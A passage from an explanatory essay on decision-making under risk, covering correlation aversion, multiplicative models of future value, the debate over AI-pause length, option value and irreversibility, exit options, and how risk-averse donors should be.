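so losing money must hurt at least as much when she is ill as when she is well. That is true for every loss only if extra health never makes money more valuable.

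It isn't obvious whether most people are correlation averse or correlation loving. Someone too ill to travel may have little use for money, which makes wealth and health complements for her and makes her correlation loving. But someone who could pay for a nurse may need money more when she is ill. Eeckhoudt and colleagues don't claim that either attitude is more rational. They cite two studies by the economists Kip Viscusi and William Evans. The first used data on workplace injuries and found a positive V_xy, while the second looked only at minor injuries and found it almost always negative.

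The idea goes back at least to a 1952 paper by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Richard (1975), in *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions*, introduced it to economics as a new type of risk aversion that exists only when utility depends on more than one attribute. He showed that additive functions, which value each attribute separately and add the results, don't have it. The liberal's function is additive, so she can be strongly averse to errors in each institution and still not care whether they happen together.

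Correlation aversion is also distinct from joint concavity. Suppose one gamble gives a village 4 units of one supply and 1 unit of the other, with each supply equally likely to be the larger. A second gamble gives it either 4 units of both or 1 unit of both, with equal probability. The table shows the expected value of each gamble under four functions.

| Value function | One high and one low | Both high or both low |
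|---|---|---|
| xy | 4 | 8.5 |
| √(xy) | 2 | 2.5 |
| log₂(xy) | 2 | 2 |
| −1/(xy) | −0.25 | −0.53 |

The function √(xy) is jointly concave, since its exponents add up to 1, but it is correlation loving. The function for the village with two wells, x + y − xy, is correlation averse but not jointly concave. A government with the square-root function should never prefer a gamble to its average outcome, but if it has to bear two risks, it should prefer them to succeed or fail together.

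Risk in one dimension can also justify caution in another. Eeckhoudt and colleagues call someone cross prudent in wealth if being richer makes a given risk to her health easier to bear. In their model, such a person saves more today if her future health becomes uncertain, even though the money can't buy treatment and her average health is unchanged. By similar reasoning, a government that expects a dangerous decade abroad might have reason to hold larger financial reserves. Whether it does depends on how the curvature of value in security changes with wealth, which joint concavity doesn't determine.

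### Who is more risk-averse?

All four functions in the table rank guaranteed bundles in the same order, because each rises whenever xy rises. They differ only in how they compare gambles. Each function after the first is a concave function of the one above it, so a council whose function is further down the table is more risk-averse.

This kind of comparison comes from Kihlstrom and Mirman's *Risk aversion with many commodities* (1974). Karni explains in *On the Correspondence Between Multivariate Risk Aversion and Risk Aversion with State-Dependent Preferences* (1981) that they observed we can compare two people's attitudes to risks in several goods only if both rank guaranteed bundles in the same order. If they do, one person is more risk-averse than the other when her utility function is a concave transformation of the other's. She will give up more to avoid any given risk.

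It makes sense to compare people's risk aversion only when they rank the outcomes the same way. Suppose a town can have a better school for certain or a coin toss for a new hospital. A voter who cares only about schools takes the school, and one who cares only about hospitals takes the toss. Their choices don't show which of them dislikes risk more. This problem doesn't arise with a single good that everyone wants more of, because people then agree on the ranking. It is common in politics, where conservatives and radicals usually disagree about which societies are better as well as about how much to gamble.

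Duncan (1977), in *A Matrix Measure of Multivariate Local Risk Aversion*, extends the Arrow–Pratt measure, the ratio of curvature to slope, to several dimensions. The ratio becomes a matrix with entries −V_ij/V_i, where V_i is the slope in dimension i and V_ij is the corresponding entry of H. For V = xy, the diagonal entries, which are the separate ratios for each supply, are zero and so show no attitude to risk. The other two entries, −1/y and −1/x, reflect the village's preference for supplies that rise and fall together. Karni (1979), in *On Multivariate Risk Aversion*, works out how two people's matrices must differ for one of them to require a higher premium for every small risk.

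### Many routes between two policies

Joint concavity concerns straight lines, but reformers don't have to follow a straight line from one policy to another. In his discussion of compromises, Buterin notes that there are many paths between two policies, just as there are between Toronto and New York. The straight line between those cities crosses Lake Ontario, while the road goes around the end of it. A bad midpoint on the straight line therefore doesn't show that every position between two policies is bad.

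Switching traffic from left to right is a similar case. A country made up of two islands of equal size can switch one island first. Half of its drivers then keep right, but nobody meets a car coming the wrong way. If the only dimension is the national share of drivers who keep right, this looks the same as a country where half the drivers on every road keep right. Measuring the share on each island separately shows the difference.

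Even when the compromise lies on a straight line between the two outcomes, the choice between it and Buterin's coin flip can depend on the line's direction. Suppose V = xy, and the two outcomes are 4 units of grain with 1 of fuel and 1 unit of grain with 4 of fuel. The midpoint has 2.5 units of each and is worth 6.25, while a coin flip has an expected value of 4. If the outcomes are instead nothing and 4 units of each, the midpoint is worth 4 and the flip has an expected value of 8. The council should therefore compromise when one outcome has more grain and the other more fuel, but flip the coin when one outcome has more of both.

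Finding a good route is still not easy. Two parties looking for a compromise in many dimensions may find one that both prefer to the average of their proposals, but they may also find an untried combination whose effects nobody can predict.

### When everything has to go right

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of humanity's future might be a product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A future of happy, free people who were all clones of one another could then fall far short of the best one, and so could a future of happy, diverse beings engineered to be drones. They draw an analogy with a person whose life is going well in every respect except for severe depression, and whose well-being may be closer to that of an average life than to that of an exceptionally good one.

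In their toy model, the factors are independent and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future has a value of about 0.03, and a future better than three-quarters of the others has a value of only 0.034. A future at the 99.9th percentile, which they treat here as the best feasible one, has a value of about 0.48. Only about 1.5 per cent of futures reach half of that.

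So a single flaw can ruin an otherwise excellent future, but this doesn't always justify caution. The expected value of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages, so independent spread in the factors doesn't lower the expected value if their averages stay the same. For example, a future with each of the five factors fixed at 0.5 is worth about 0.03, the same as the expected value of the random futures in the model.

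If the factors succeed or fail together, a wider spread of outcomes raises expected value. A guaranteed future in which all five factors stand at 0.6 is worth 0.078, the product of the factors. A gamble that has a 10 per cent chance of perfection and otherwise leaves some factor at zero has an expected value of 0.1. A consequentialist who accepts the model should take the gamble, even though it will probably destroy everything of value.

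She should be more careful when things are already going well. If all five factors stand at 0.9, raising one of them to 1 increases the value of the future by about 11 per cent, but a 10 per cent risk of reducing any factor to zero would cancel that gain. Under the multiplicative model, she should also focus on weaker factors, because the same improvement adds more value there. If one factor stands at 0.2 and another at 0.9, raising the weaker one by 0.1 increases their product by 0.09, while raising the stronger one by 0.1 increases it by only 0.02.

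These results depend on the scale chosen for each factor. There is no obvious sense in which a civilisation has half of the possible autonomy, and a different scale would change both the distribution of each factor and the formula for combining them. The model illustrates how one flaw could remove most of the value, but estimating how likely that is would require an independent way to measure the factors.

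### Do longer pauses bring rising returns?

A disagreement about pausing AI development depends on the same multiplication. In an online exchange, Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher who writes about AI risk, argued that without a long pause, perhaps of several decades, humanity may fail to solve at least one of the problems AI will raise. His examples were the welfare of AI systems, the concentration of power, and the use of AI to manipulate people.

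MacAskill also favours slowing down, but he expects short delays to bring much of the benefit. He argued that the value of prolonging a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software is at least as concave as the logarithm of the period's length. A logarithm rises by the same amount with each doubling, so stretching the period from six months to a year would be worth as much as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and would be much easier to achieve. He thinks the true value function is even more concave, partly because more time adds nothing to a problem that is already completely solved.

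Dai replied that the curve may be convex, at least at first. (He also said that his original argument didn't depend on it.) If humanity must solve several problems to get a near-optimal future, its chance of success is the product of its chances on each problem. He gave the example

f(x) = 1 − 2^−(1+x/10).

If the chance of failing to solve a problem starts at one-half and halves with every ten years of a pause, then f(x), the chance of solving it in a pause of x years, is concave everywhere. But f⁴, the chance of solving four such problems if they are independent, is not.

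| Length of pause | One problem, f | Four problems, f⁴ | Eight problems, f⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| 10 years | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| 20 years | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| 30 years | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.6 |

Let q be the chance of failure on each problem, so that f = 1 − q. For N problems, the second derivative of f^N has the same sign as Nq − 1, so the curve is convex while q is above 1/N and concave once q falls below it. With four problems, q reaches 1/4 at x = 10, and with eight it reaches 1/8 at x = 20. Each further doubling of the number of problems extends the convex stretch by ten years.

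With four problems the convexity is weak, since a 10-year pause brings 48 per cent of the improvement from a 20-year pause. The figure is 28 per cent with eight problems and 67 per cent with one. Suppose campaigners can either secure a 10-year pause for certain or hold out for a 20-year one and risk getting nothing. If they care only about the chance of solving every problem, they should hold out when their chance of winning the longer pause is above the percentage for that number of problems. Even with eight problems, a 10-year pause is well worth having if nothing better is available.

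Dai's calculation assumes that the problems are independent and that solving only some of them is worth little. If a wiser society would solve all four together and a foolish one would solve none, the chance of complete success is f, and the curve is concave from the start. The expected share of the future's value is also f if each problem accounts for a quarter of that value and solving it secures that quarter. MacAskill's own work with Moorhouse gives some support to Dai's assumption that partial success is worth little, since in their multiplicative model one failure can destroy most of the value.

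Dai gave two further reasons for convexity. A long pause might allow people to enhance human intelligence, and each new generation of enhanced people could speed up the work. Humanity might also reach a threshold where it understood enough to make a near-optimal decision about AI, so the last bit of effort needed to reach that threshold would be extremely valuable.

The threshold argument is weaker if nobody knows where the threshold is, and MacAskill stressed how uncertain the difficulty of these problems is. Suppose a pause achieves everything if it lasts at least T years and nothing otherwise. The expected value of a pause of x years is then the probability that T is at most x. If T is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 30 years, that probability rises in a straight line, and a 15-year pause is worth half as much as a 30-year one. If T is as likely to lie between one and two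 years as between ten and twenty, expected value grows logarithmically over that range, as MacAskill suggests. Each extra year adds more than the last only where longer thresholds are more likely than shorter ones. Dai may well believe this about problems as old as the nature of consciousness.

### Spreading effort across uncertain goals

Someone may know exactly what each policy will achieve and still be unsure which achievements matter. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) examines this uncertainty with a robot that can move left or right along a row of squares. One possible goal rewards the robot for each turn it spends on the left-hand square, and another rewards it for each turn on the right-hand square. If the robot thinks the first goal is even slightly more likely to be correct, it maximises expected reward by going to the left-hand square and staying there for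 ever.

The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. Armstrong argues that the robot's policy is optimal, although it seems to commit a similar error by ignoring a goal that may well be correct. Moving back and forth would waste turns on the squares in between. Someone who cared about only one of the goals, and didn't yet know which the robot would consider more likely, would want it to commit to the likelier one.

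The result changes if returns diminish. Suppose an agent has 100 units of effort to divide between two goals, and each goal's value is the square root of the effort it receives. If the agent gives one goal a 60 per cent chance of being right and the other 40 per cent, it should put about 69 units into the first and 31 into the second. This gives an expected value of 7.2, compared with 6 for putting everything into the more likely goal. If value is linear, the agent should put all 100 units into the more likely goal, whether its chance of being right is 51 per cent or 99. In Armstrong's example, even a very slight decline in returns makes the robot keep going back to both squares.

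He suspects that people fear single-minded machines partly because they implicitly know that their own values are not linear. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun wouldn't be as good as an ideal one. That seems right, but the example combines two reasons to spread effort. Someone who is unsure whether friendship or fun is valuable should divide her effort between them if each has diminishing returns. If neither is worth much without the other, she should divide it even if she is sure that both are valuable.

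The available options can also favour a compromise. Suppose one policy fully achieves the likelier goal, a second fully achieves the other, and a third achieves 70 per cent of each. An agent with linear values should choose the third policy unless it is more than 70 per cent sure of one of the goals. Armstrong describes this in terms of the Pareto boundary, the set of policies that can't be improved for one goal without becoming worse for another. If the boundary bulges outward, the best policy usually achieves part of every goal, and small errors in the probabilities do little harm. If it is flat, a small error can make the agent switch from pursuing only one goal to pursuing only another.

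Spreading effort across several goals doesn't protect an agent if the right goal isn't among them. Armstrong considers including the right goal the hardest condition to meet, because that goal may be complicated and a learning process may be more likely to produce simple substitutes. The goals also have to be on comparable scales, or the agent will put most of its effort into whichever is easiest to satisfy in large amounts.

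A reader of *When Goodharting is optimal* commented that an agent unsure how quickly returns diminish might average over several possible curves, and the straightest would then dominate. At 100 units, for example, a linear function reaches 100 while the square root reaches only 10, so an agent that thought both equally likely would act almost as if value were linear. Armstrong's reply is to rescale the curves before averaging them. If both reach 1 at 100 units, they have equal influence on the average, but someone still has to justify choosing 100 units. At 25 units, the square-root curve would then be at 0.5 and the straight line at 0.25. If the curves were equated at 25 units instead, the straight line would be worth twice as much as the square root at 100.

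## How do exit, floors and irreversible choices change the answer?

So far we have assumed that the liberal must live with whatever a reform brings. In practice she may be able to respond to a failure by moving to another country or persuading the government to repeal the reform. Such later choices can reverse the case for caution, or create one where concavity does not.

### Leaving a failed reform

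In *Analytic radicalism*, Taylor modifies Brennan and Hamlin's argument by assuming that people can move to another jurisdiction when institutions at home decline. Exit sets a floor under their welfare, so failure harms them less. He concludes that people who are risk-neutral about value can become "quasi-risk seeking", and that this justifies a radical disposition "under some circumstances".

Suppose a reform is equally likely to move society from 3 to 0, which the liberal values at 100, or to 6, which she values at 64. Without an exit, she refuses the reform, because its expected value is 82 and remaining at 3 is worth 91. Now suppose that once she has seen the result, she can move abroad to a life worth 90 to her after the costs of moving. She stays if society lands at 0 and leaves if it lands at 6, so the reform is worth 95, the average of 100 and 90, and she should accept it. An exit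 worth m makes the reform worth ½(100 + m), which is more than 91 when m is above 82, so she should accept the reform even if life abroad would be a good deal worse than her present life.

Exit also lowers the chance of success she requires. Without it, she would gamble between 0 and 6 only if the chance of reaching 0 was above 75 per cent. With an exit worth 90, she would gamble at any chance above 10 per cent.

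The liberal still values societies as she did before, but because she can exit, landing in a society at x is now worth the larger of V(x) and 90. The graph is a hill with flat ground on both sides, and it bends upward where the hill meets the flat ground, about 3.2 on either side of the ideal. The status quo, at 3, is close to one of these bends and is worth 91. A coin toss that moves society to either 2 or 4 is worth 90 without exit and 93 with it. The average position is still 3, so here she gains from the spread itself.

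She is as cautious as before about gambles that could never make her want to leave. If society were at 1, staying would be worth 99 and a toss between 0 and 2 would be worth 98, with or without the exit. A wider spread of outcomes also lowers the value of a reform aimed at her ideal, although the floor limits the loss. Without an exit, a reform whose errors follow a bell curve beats the status quo only if their standard deviation is below 3. With an exit worth 90, the limit is about 17.

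Brooks re-examined both sides of this exchange in 2015. He reads Taylor as claiming that a "sufficiently strong" exit option may provide a case for radicalism, and he finds implicit assumptions and understated distinctions in the literature on analytic conservatism. One easily missed assumption in the coin toss above is that the liberal can leave at once. If she has to spend the first third of the relevant years in the failed society, her average value after a failure is about 81.3, just below the 82 she needs.

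The example also assumes that exit adds nothing to the value of the status quo. If society might drift from 3 to 2 or 4 without any reform, being able to leave raises the value of doing nothing from 90 to 93. The reform is still better at 95, but by 2 rather than 5. Exit changes the decision only for someone who would otherwise refuse the toss, and the idealist would take it anyway.

### Who can leave, and where to?

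The reform is worth 95 only to someone who can leave. A consequentialist advising a government must also count people who are too old, poor or ill to move and people whom no other country will admit. Suppose every citizen values societies as the liberal does, and a share p of them can leave. The average value of the reform is then 82 + 13p, so it beats the status quo only if more than 69 per cent of citizens can leave. If most doctors and taxpayers leave, the failed society may become worse for those who remain. If its value to them falls from 64 to 44, the required share rises to 83 per cent.

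People who can leave easily therefore have reason to support gambles that those who can't should oppose. A legislature full of people with foreign passports and savings abroad might vote for the reform because it is worth 95 to them, although it is worth only 82 to citizens who can't leave.

Easy exit may also make failures harder to repair. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* contrasted leaving with staying and pressing for improvement, which he called "voice". Fifty years later, Schoppa's *Taking Voice Seriously* criticises writers who conclude that power comes only from being able to leave easily. Schoppa argues that people with few chances to leave can be led to act together and speak up. If he is right, a country that makes leaving easier gives some of its citizens a better floor but may reduce the chance that anyone will fix what went wrong.

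Governments partly control how easy it is to leave. Friedman and Taylor (2012), in *Seasteading*, describe a catch-22 for people who want more competition among governments, because better rules require competition but getting competition requires changing the rules. They propose using technology to build permanent, autonomous communities on the ocean, which people could found without first reforming any existing state. A family with a floating house could take it along when it leaves, whereas a family that sells an ordinary house in a failing country may get very little for it.

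On land, a government whose reform fails may close the border when people most need to leave, as East Germany did with the Berlin Wall. The formula for the share of citizens who can leave also covers this risk. If everyone can leave now, but the border has only probability p of staying open if the reform fails, the reform is again worth 82 + 13p.

The failure might also reach the places people would flee to. If every country adopts the same mistaken reform, the liberal finds societies at 6 wherever she goes, and moving only adds to her losses. A mistake in one country's banking rules can cause a recession in countries with sensible rules. Human extinction is the extreme case, since it leaves no exit. Taylor's argument is therefore strongest for reforms that one jurisdiction tries while others keep different arrangements, and it doesn't support a large reform made everywhere at once.

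Other floors, such as unemployment insurance or a government's guarantee to a bank, can also encourage boldness, but an impartial consequentialist has to count the losses of whoever pays for them. Suppose a neighbouring state compensates the liberal's society after a failed reform, raising the value of that outcome from 64 to 90, and the neighbour's citizens lose 26 as a result. The gamble is now worth 95 to the liberal's society, but it is still worth 82 overall after subtracting the neighbour's expected loss of 13.

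A whole society can leave a failed reform by repealing it. If it can return from 6 to 3 with a total loss of c, including whatever its citizens suffer before the repeal takes effect, failure leaves it with 91 − c. The reform is then worth trying if c is below 9. This works without anyone emigrating, but only if the government can undo the reform.

### Choices that cannot be undone

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a proposed ring road around Paris that would irreversibly destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their expected values will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are risk-neutral. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, reached a similar conclusion about activities that permanently harm the environment. They quote the economist Allen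 Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage had treated "a stochastic or probabilistic phenomenon as being deterministic".

Suppose a village owns a forest and can preserve it or clear it for farming. Cleared land yields 10 in each of two periods, but the village can never restore the forest once it is cleared. Preserving the forest yields nothing in the first period and either 36 or 0 in the second, with equal chances, depending on whether the forest turns out to protect the village's water supply. These numbers are amounts of value, so the village council adds them up and maximises the expected total.

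Clearing the forest now is worth 20. If the council will learn nothing more before the second period, preserving the forest is worth at most 18, so the council should clear it now. But suppose hydrologists will discover before then whether the forest is worth 36 or nothing. The council can then keep the forest in the first case, or clear it and gain 10 in the second. Waiting has an expected value of 23, the average of 36 and 10, so the council should wait.

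The same Anthony Fisher later set out the general calculation. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, compares a planner who will choose after learning the truth with one who plans on averages alone. Let P be the second-period benefit of preserving the land and D that of developing it. Given that nobody develops the land in the first period, the difference between the two planners' expected values is

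E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D]).

This is the option value of preservation, which for the forest is 23 − 18 = 5. It can never be negative, because a planner who learns the truth can still do what she would have done without it. Fisher remarks that planning on averages may seem irrational, but that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have done it.

Learning improves the council's prospects overall by only 3, not 5, because without it the council's best plan was to clear the forest for 20. Hanemann (1989) draws this distinction between option value (the 5) and the value of information in the whole decision (the 3) in *Information and the concept of option value*.

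Arrow and Fisher originally called their quantity "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from an older kind of option value, which is related to risk aversion and can be positive or negative. Quasi-option value doesn't depend on risk aversion. The village's value is linear, so its reason to wait doesn't come from concavity.

Clearing the land can still be the best choice when the option value of waiting is positive. If cleared land yielded 14 a period, clearing it now would be worth 28 and waiting would be worth 25, so the council should go ahead. The prospect of learning raises the yield that clearing must exceed from 9 a period to 12.

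The argument also applies to business investments, since Fisher shows that his formula is equivalent to one that the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck use for them. Suppose a factory costs 1,000 coins to build and makes one widget a year. Widgets now sell for 100 coins, and from next year the price will be either 150 or 50 forever, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building now has an expected profit of 100 coins in present value. A firm that waits a year will build only if the price rises, for a profit of 650 coins. Waiting is worth about 295 coins today, even though the firm gives up a year's sales.

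### Choosing again after learning

The forest and the exit from a failed reform are the same calculation. The liberal learns how the reform turned out and takes the better of that society and a life abroad worth 90. The council learns what the forest is worth and takes the better of that and farmland worth 10. In both cases the value of the prospect is the average of a maximum:

½·max(100, 90) + ½·max(64, 90) = 95,

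½·max(36, 10) + ½·max(0, 10) = 23.

The larger of an uncertain quantity and a fixed one is a convex function of the uncertain quantity, flat up to the fixed amount and rising one for one above it. By Jensen's inequality, the expected value of being able to choose after learning the uncertain quantity is therefore higher when its possible values are more spread out around the same average. The table shows this for forests whose second-period benefit averages 18. Clearing the land now is worth 20 in every row.

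| Second-period benefit of the forest | Waiting, no learning | Waiting, then learning |
|---|---|---|
| 18 for certain | 18 | 18 |
| 28 or 8, even chances | 18 | 19 |
| 36 or 0, even chances | 18 | 23 |
| 72 with a 25 per cent chance, otherwise 0 | 18 | 25.5 |

Being able to choose again matters in both cases, giving the liberal a reason to try radical reform and the council a reason to conserve the forest. The liberal can still leave after the reform, but the council can't reverse its decision once the forest is cleared. A consequentialist therefore has reason to be bold with policies she can abandon once she sees how they work, and careful with policies that remove that option.

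This can conflict with a preference for narrow spreads. Clearing the forest brings a guaranteed total of 20, while waiting brings 36 or 10. If the council's value were the logarithm of the total instead of the total, waiting would be only as good as a guaranteed 19, and the council should clear the forest immediately. An agent with a sufficiently concave value function may make an irreversible choice because its outcome is certain.

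The council also has to expect to learn something. If the hydrologists have a probability L of finding the answer in time, waiting is worth 18 + 5L, so L has to be above 40 per cent for waiting to be worthwhile. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum essay, argues more generally that delay can be better than acting now only if we expect to make a better-informed decision later or expect the action itself to become more beneficial.

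The value of waiting also depends on whether the later decision-maker uses the information well. A future council might clear the forest even if the forest turned out to protect the water supply. If the present council thinks its successor will either choose well or clear the forest regardless, waiting is better only if the chance of a good successor is above 77 per cent. A council that expects bad successors may therefore prefer to bind them, for instance by giving the forest permanent legal protection. But permanent protection is worth only 18, because it also prevents a good successor from clearing a useless forest.

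Irreversibility comes in degrees, as the forum essay also notes. Suppose the village could clear the land now and replant at a cost of c if the hydrologists found that it needed the forest. If replanting is worth doing in the bad case, clearing now is worth 33 − c/2, which is more than waiting is worth when c is below 20. A council should normally go ahead with an ambitious project that is cheap to reverse, and see what happens.

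### When acting is the way to learn

The forest example assumes that the hydrologists will learn the truth whatever the council does. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning" and notes that Arrow and Fisher's result was about such cases. But often nobody can find out what a policy does until someone tries it.

Suppose the village has ten similar forests. Either all of them protect the water supply or none do, and the council can find out only by clearing one. Clearing all ten is worth 200, and preserving them all is worth 180. Clearing one is worth 20 and lets the council make an informed decision about the other nine. Those nine are then worth 23 each, which brings the total to 227. The prospect of learning now favours an irreversible act, as long as the act is small. The same reasoning justifies Mill's "experiments in living".

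Hanemann (1989) warns that some conclusions about option value need to change when planners can choose among many levels of development. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* gives conditions for the "irreversibility effect" and finds that it holds more widely than economists had generally recognised. But the effect fails when people have a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, meaning they are very reluctant to accept less in one period for more in another.

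### When waiting is the irreversible choice

Doing nothing keeps the council's options open in the forest example, but a government that does nothing about a dying species loses the option of saving it. Suppose a breeding programme costs 4 now and another 10 later if the government continues it. The species will turn out to be worth either 20 or 4, with equal chances, and the government will know which before the second payment. If the government had to make both payments, the programme would lose 2 on average, since the expected benefit is 12 and the total cost is 14. But the government can stop after the first payment, and will continue only if the species is worth 20, so the programme has an expected value of 1 after all costs. The option to stop therefore makes the programme worth starting before the government knows what the species is worth.

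Species are sometimes unexpectedly useful. Heal and Millner (2017), in *Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Environmental Economics*, describe a bacterial strain from Lake Ruiru in Kenya that Bayer used to make a diabetes drug, which had sales of at least €4 billion in the two decades after 1990. Examples like this are selected because they succeeded, so they don't show how often species prove useful. A government would need to know that before it could put numbers like 20 and 4 on a species.

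Political opportunities can also disappear. A government may have the majority it needs to rescue a pension fund this year and lose it at the next election. If it waits for a better study, it may find the right answer only after it has lost the votes to act on it. It should weigh what the study might reveal against the chance of losing the opportunity, and ask whether it could now pass a reform that a later government could adjust.

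In many cases both acting and waiting have permanent consequences. The OECD notes that policies can have irreversible costs, such as spending on equipment with only one use, as well as irreversible benefits. A government that builds wind farms can't recover most of the money if global warming proves milder than expected, and one that waits can't easily remove the carbon dioxide that accumulates in the meantime. The value of waiting also depends on how soon scientists will know more. Heal and Millner show twenty published probability distributions for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and these still differ significantly. If they differ as much in twenty years, a government that delayed in order to learn will have let carbon dioxide accumulate without getting the information it was waiting for.

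## Whose risk counts when one actor is a small part of the whole?

The village council controls its whole harvest, but most people who want to do good control only a small part of what they care about. A donor to malaria research may supply a ten-thousandth of its funds. If she is an impartial consequentialist, she cares how much the research receives in total and not who gave it, so the spread that matters to her is the spread of the total. (Someone who wants to make a difference herself may see this differently.)

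Suppose 1,000 donors hold one unit of money each for the same cause, and V is the natural logarithm of the total. One donor can toss a fair coin to gain or lose half a unit. The total would then be 1,000.5 or 999.5, and its certainty equivalent is only about 0.0001 units below 1,000, because the logarithm, though concave everywhere, is nearly straight between those two values. If V were the logarithm of her own gift, the certainty equivalent of the same toss would be 0.134 units below her original one unit, a gap over a thousand times as large.

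If all 1,000 donors bet on the same toss, the total is either 1,500 or 500 units. This gamble is equivalent to a sure 866, which is 134 less than the expected total of 1,000. If each donor tosses her own coin, most of the gains and losses cancel, and the shortfall for all of them together is about 0.125 units.

A shared bet is worse than independent bets because each donor wins when money is plentiful and loses when it is scarce. If the other 999 have bet on heads, an extra unit adds about 1/1,500 to V after heads and 1/500 after tails. The last donor should therefore join them only if she would win at least about 1.5 units on heads, three times her loss on tails. If she can bet on tails instead, she should do so even if she would win only 0.17 units on tails and lose half a unit on heads.

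In general, let T be the total without her bet, and let g be a small bet that averages zero. The change in expected value is roughly

cov(V′(T), g) + ½E[V″(T) × g²].

If her bet is independent of everyone else's, the covariance is zero, and the other term is tiny when g is small compared with T. Risk then reduces the expected value of her bet very little. The reduction becomes substantial when many actors share a bet, because the covariance is then negative, or when one actor's bet is large compared with the total.

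### Spreading a risk over many people

Being a small part of the whole doesn't make an actor's gamble less harmful if the loss stays in one place. Suppose 1,000 villages each have 100 sacks of grain, and the value of each village's grain is the square root of the number of sacks. One village bets 50 sacks on a fair coin. If it has to live on whatever it has left, the bet is as bad as losing 6.7 sacks for certain, however many other villages there are. If all the villages share the gain or loss equally, each gains or loses a twentieth of a sack. For the villages together, the bet is then as bad as losing about 0.006 sacks for certain.

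Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind proved a theorem of this kind for public investments in 1970. When n people share a risk equally, the cost to each is roughly proportional to 1/n², so the total cost is roughly proportional to 1/n and approaches zero as n grows. Gallagher and Snow consider the fall in the total cost more decisive than the fall in each person's risk. If only each person's risk fell, very small costs to a hundred million people could still add up to a large one. *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy* (Gardner, 1979) quotes a passage in which Arrow and Lind stress that their result comes from spreading each risk over many people, not from pooling many investments. Arrow and Lind conclude that a government should judge such investments by their expected returns and ignore the uncertainty.

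The theorem needs strong conditions. According to *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, the benefits must be independent of the economy's systematic risk, which affects nearly everyone at once. Foldes and Rees (1977), in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem*, point out that returns on infrastructure and basic industries are often highly correlated with national income. Each person's share may also not shrink as the population grows, because a larger population needs a larger electricity grid, and the benefits of a public good such as clean air aren't divided among the people who enjoy them. Other projects help or harm only a small group, such as a village that has to bear its own loss.

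Taxes cause a further difficulty, because even if a project's returns are unrelated to private incomes, the government may use them to change tax rates, and the effect on each person then depends on her income. Foldes and Rees conclude that the theorem applies only in "extremely restricted" circumstances. Their criticism is a reason not to ignore risk altogether, but a government can still apply a very small penalty for risk if many taxpayers share a project's returns and those returns depend little on the state of the economy.

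### The case for bold donors

An early argument for taking risks in order to give relied on the donor's small share of total giving. In *Salary or startup?*, written in 2012 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman describes Sam, a Google engineer considering starting a company. In the data he cites, founding teams with venture capital made an average of $9.2 million from their shares, but two-thirds made less than $1 million.

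The value of this gamble to someone depends on their coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is the Arrow–Pratt ratio multiplied by the amount of money. The coefficient is 0 for a linear value function and 1 for a logarithmic one. Someone with a coefficient of 1 would value the founders' gamble as much as a guaranteed $2 million, and someone with a coefficient of 3 would value it as much as a guaranteed $0.6 million.

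Those figures apply to money Sam spends on himself. A tenth pair of shoes would do him little good, but a tenth donation can vaccinate a tenth child. Shulman therefore suggests that Sam can often treat a donation of $1,000 as no better than a 1 in 10 chance of donating $10,000, provided his donations don't become so large that they use up the cause's best opportunities.

Tomasik (2013) also recommends that donors to large charities be nearly risk-neutral, because a group with a budget of about $1 million can probably use another $100,000 almost as well as the last. He recommends caution to donors who support a new charity with few other funders, because the first money determines whether it starts. Caution matters less if many people might fund the charity, since at least one of them will probably become rich.

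He doesn't think value stays linear for very large sums, either. He guesses that he could do only 300 to 500 times as much good with $1 billion as with $1 million, because finding hundreds of excellent charities is much harder than finding one or two.

### Markets fall for everyone

Paul Christiano, later known for his work on AI safety, rejected the argument from small shares in 2013. Most donors hold similar investments, so when the market falls, they lose money together. He estimated that people's giving rises roughly in proportion to their income. If investors do 10 per cent better, any cause can expect about 10 per cent more money, whether it has one donor or a million.

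In an efficient market, donors can't avoid this by each holding different assets. Two investors with equally good and imperfectly correlated portfolios can both reduce their risk by swapping half of what they own, and investors go on making such trades until everyone's fortunes follow the market as a whole.

Suppose the 1,000 donors can all bet on one coin, and each would gain 0.6 units on heads and lose 0.5 on tails. A donor who assumes that nobody else will bet should accept, because her expected gain of 0.05 far outweighs the risk. But if all 1,000 reason this way, the total will be either 1,600 or 500, which is equivalent to only 894 for certain. They would do best if about 167 of them took the bet, or if each took a sixth of it, which would be equivalent to 1,004 for certain. If each had her own coin, they should all bet, which would be equivalent to nearly 1,050.

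A small donor therefore needs to know what the other donors are doing. If too few have taken the bet, she should take as much of it as she can, and if too many have, she should take none. Christiano still favoured risky investments, partly because he suspected that other altruists invested too cautiously. He also thought that shares paid enough extra to compensate even a donor with a logarithmic value function for the risk.

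Tomasik accepted part of the objection. He cited figures showing that donations to Yale fell by 28 per cent in 2008–09, while the stock market fell by 38 per cent. In his example, a charity prevents one unit of suffering with each dollar up to $100 million and 0.9 units with each dollar after that. A boom leaves it with $110 million and a crash with $90 million. If the two are equally likely, a donor should accept a small bet that pays at least $1.11 in a boom for each dollar it loses in a crash. That is much less than the three-to-one odds in the logarithmic example, because the value of an extra dollar changes by only a tenth. Tomasik concluded that altruists should still be much closer to risk-neutral than most investors.

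### How curved is the value of giving?

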